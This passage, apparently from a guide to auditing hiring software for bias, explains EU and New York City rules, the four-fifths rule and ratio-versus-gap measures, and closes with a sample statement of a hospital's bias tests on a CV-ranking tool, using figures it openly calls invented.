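Those duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

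New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, deals more directly with outcomes. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had the tool independently audited within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it gives them high scores. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not set a minimum ratio between the groups' rates.

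Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and a result above or below 80% does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact.

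In the hospital example, 15% of qualified women and 24% of qualified men reached the top 20. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.625, well below four-fifths. But a ratio and a gap in percentage points can lead to different verdicts. If the rates were 15.5% and 20%, the gap of 4.5 points would be within the hospital's five-point margin, but the ratio of 0.775 would still be below four-fifths. A certificate therefore has to state both the measure and the threshold.

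### A model statement

Suppose the supplier stops the software from comparing working hours, and the hospital repeats its tests. The word vectors have not changed, so the word-list scores are the same as before. With invented figures, the hospital could truthfully state:

> In November 2026, the hospital tested version 4.2 of the CV-ranking software, which used the supplier's word vectors of 3 March 2026, on English-language applications for engineering jobs. On WEAT 6, a standard list of American first names and words for careers and family, the effect size was 0.10. On a list of applicants' first names and words from the hospital's engineering and nursing postings, it was 0.95. The vectors still associate engineering more strongly with men's names than with women's. Before testing the software, the hospital and staff representatives agreed that a gap of five percentage points or more between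 qualified women and men in reaching the top 20 would be unacceptable. In 24 past recruitment rounds not used in the repair, 235 of 1,200 qualified women (19.6%) and 245 of 1,200 qualified men (20.4%) reached the top 20. The 90% confidence interval for the men's advantage runs from −1.9 to 3.5 points, within the agreed margin. Changing only the first name moved a CV by one place on average. The hospital did not test nursing jobs, applications in other languages, or differences by ethnicity, age or disability, and it had too few non-binary applicants to compare. The results do not cover recruiters' decisions after the ranking, other employers, or later versions of the software or vectors. The hospital does not claim that the software or its word vectors are free of stereotypes.
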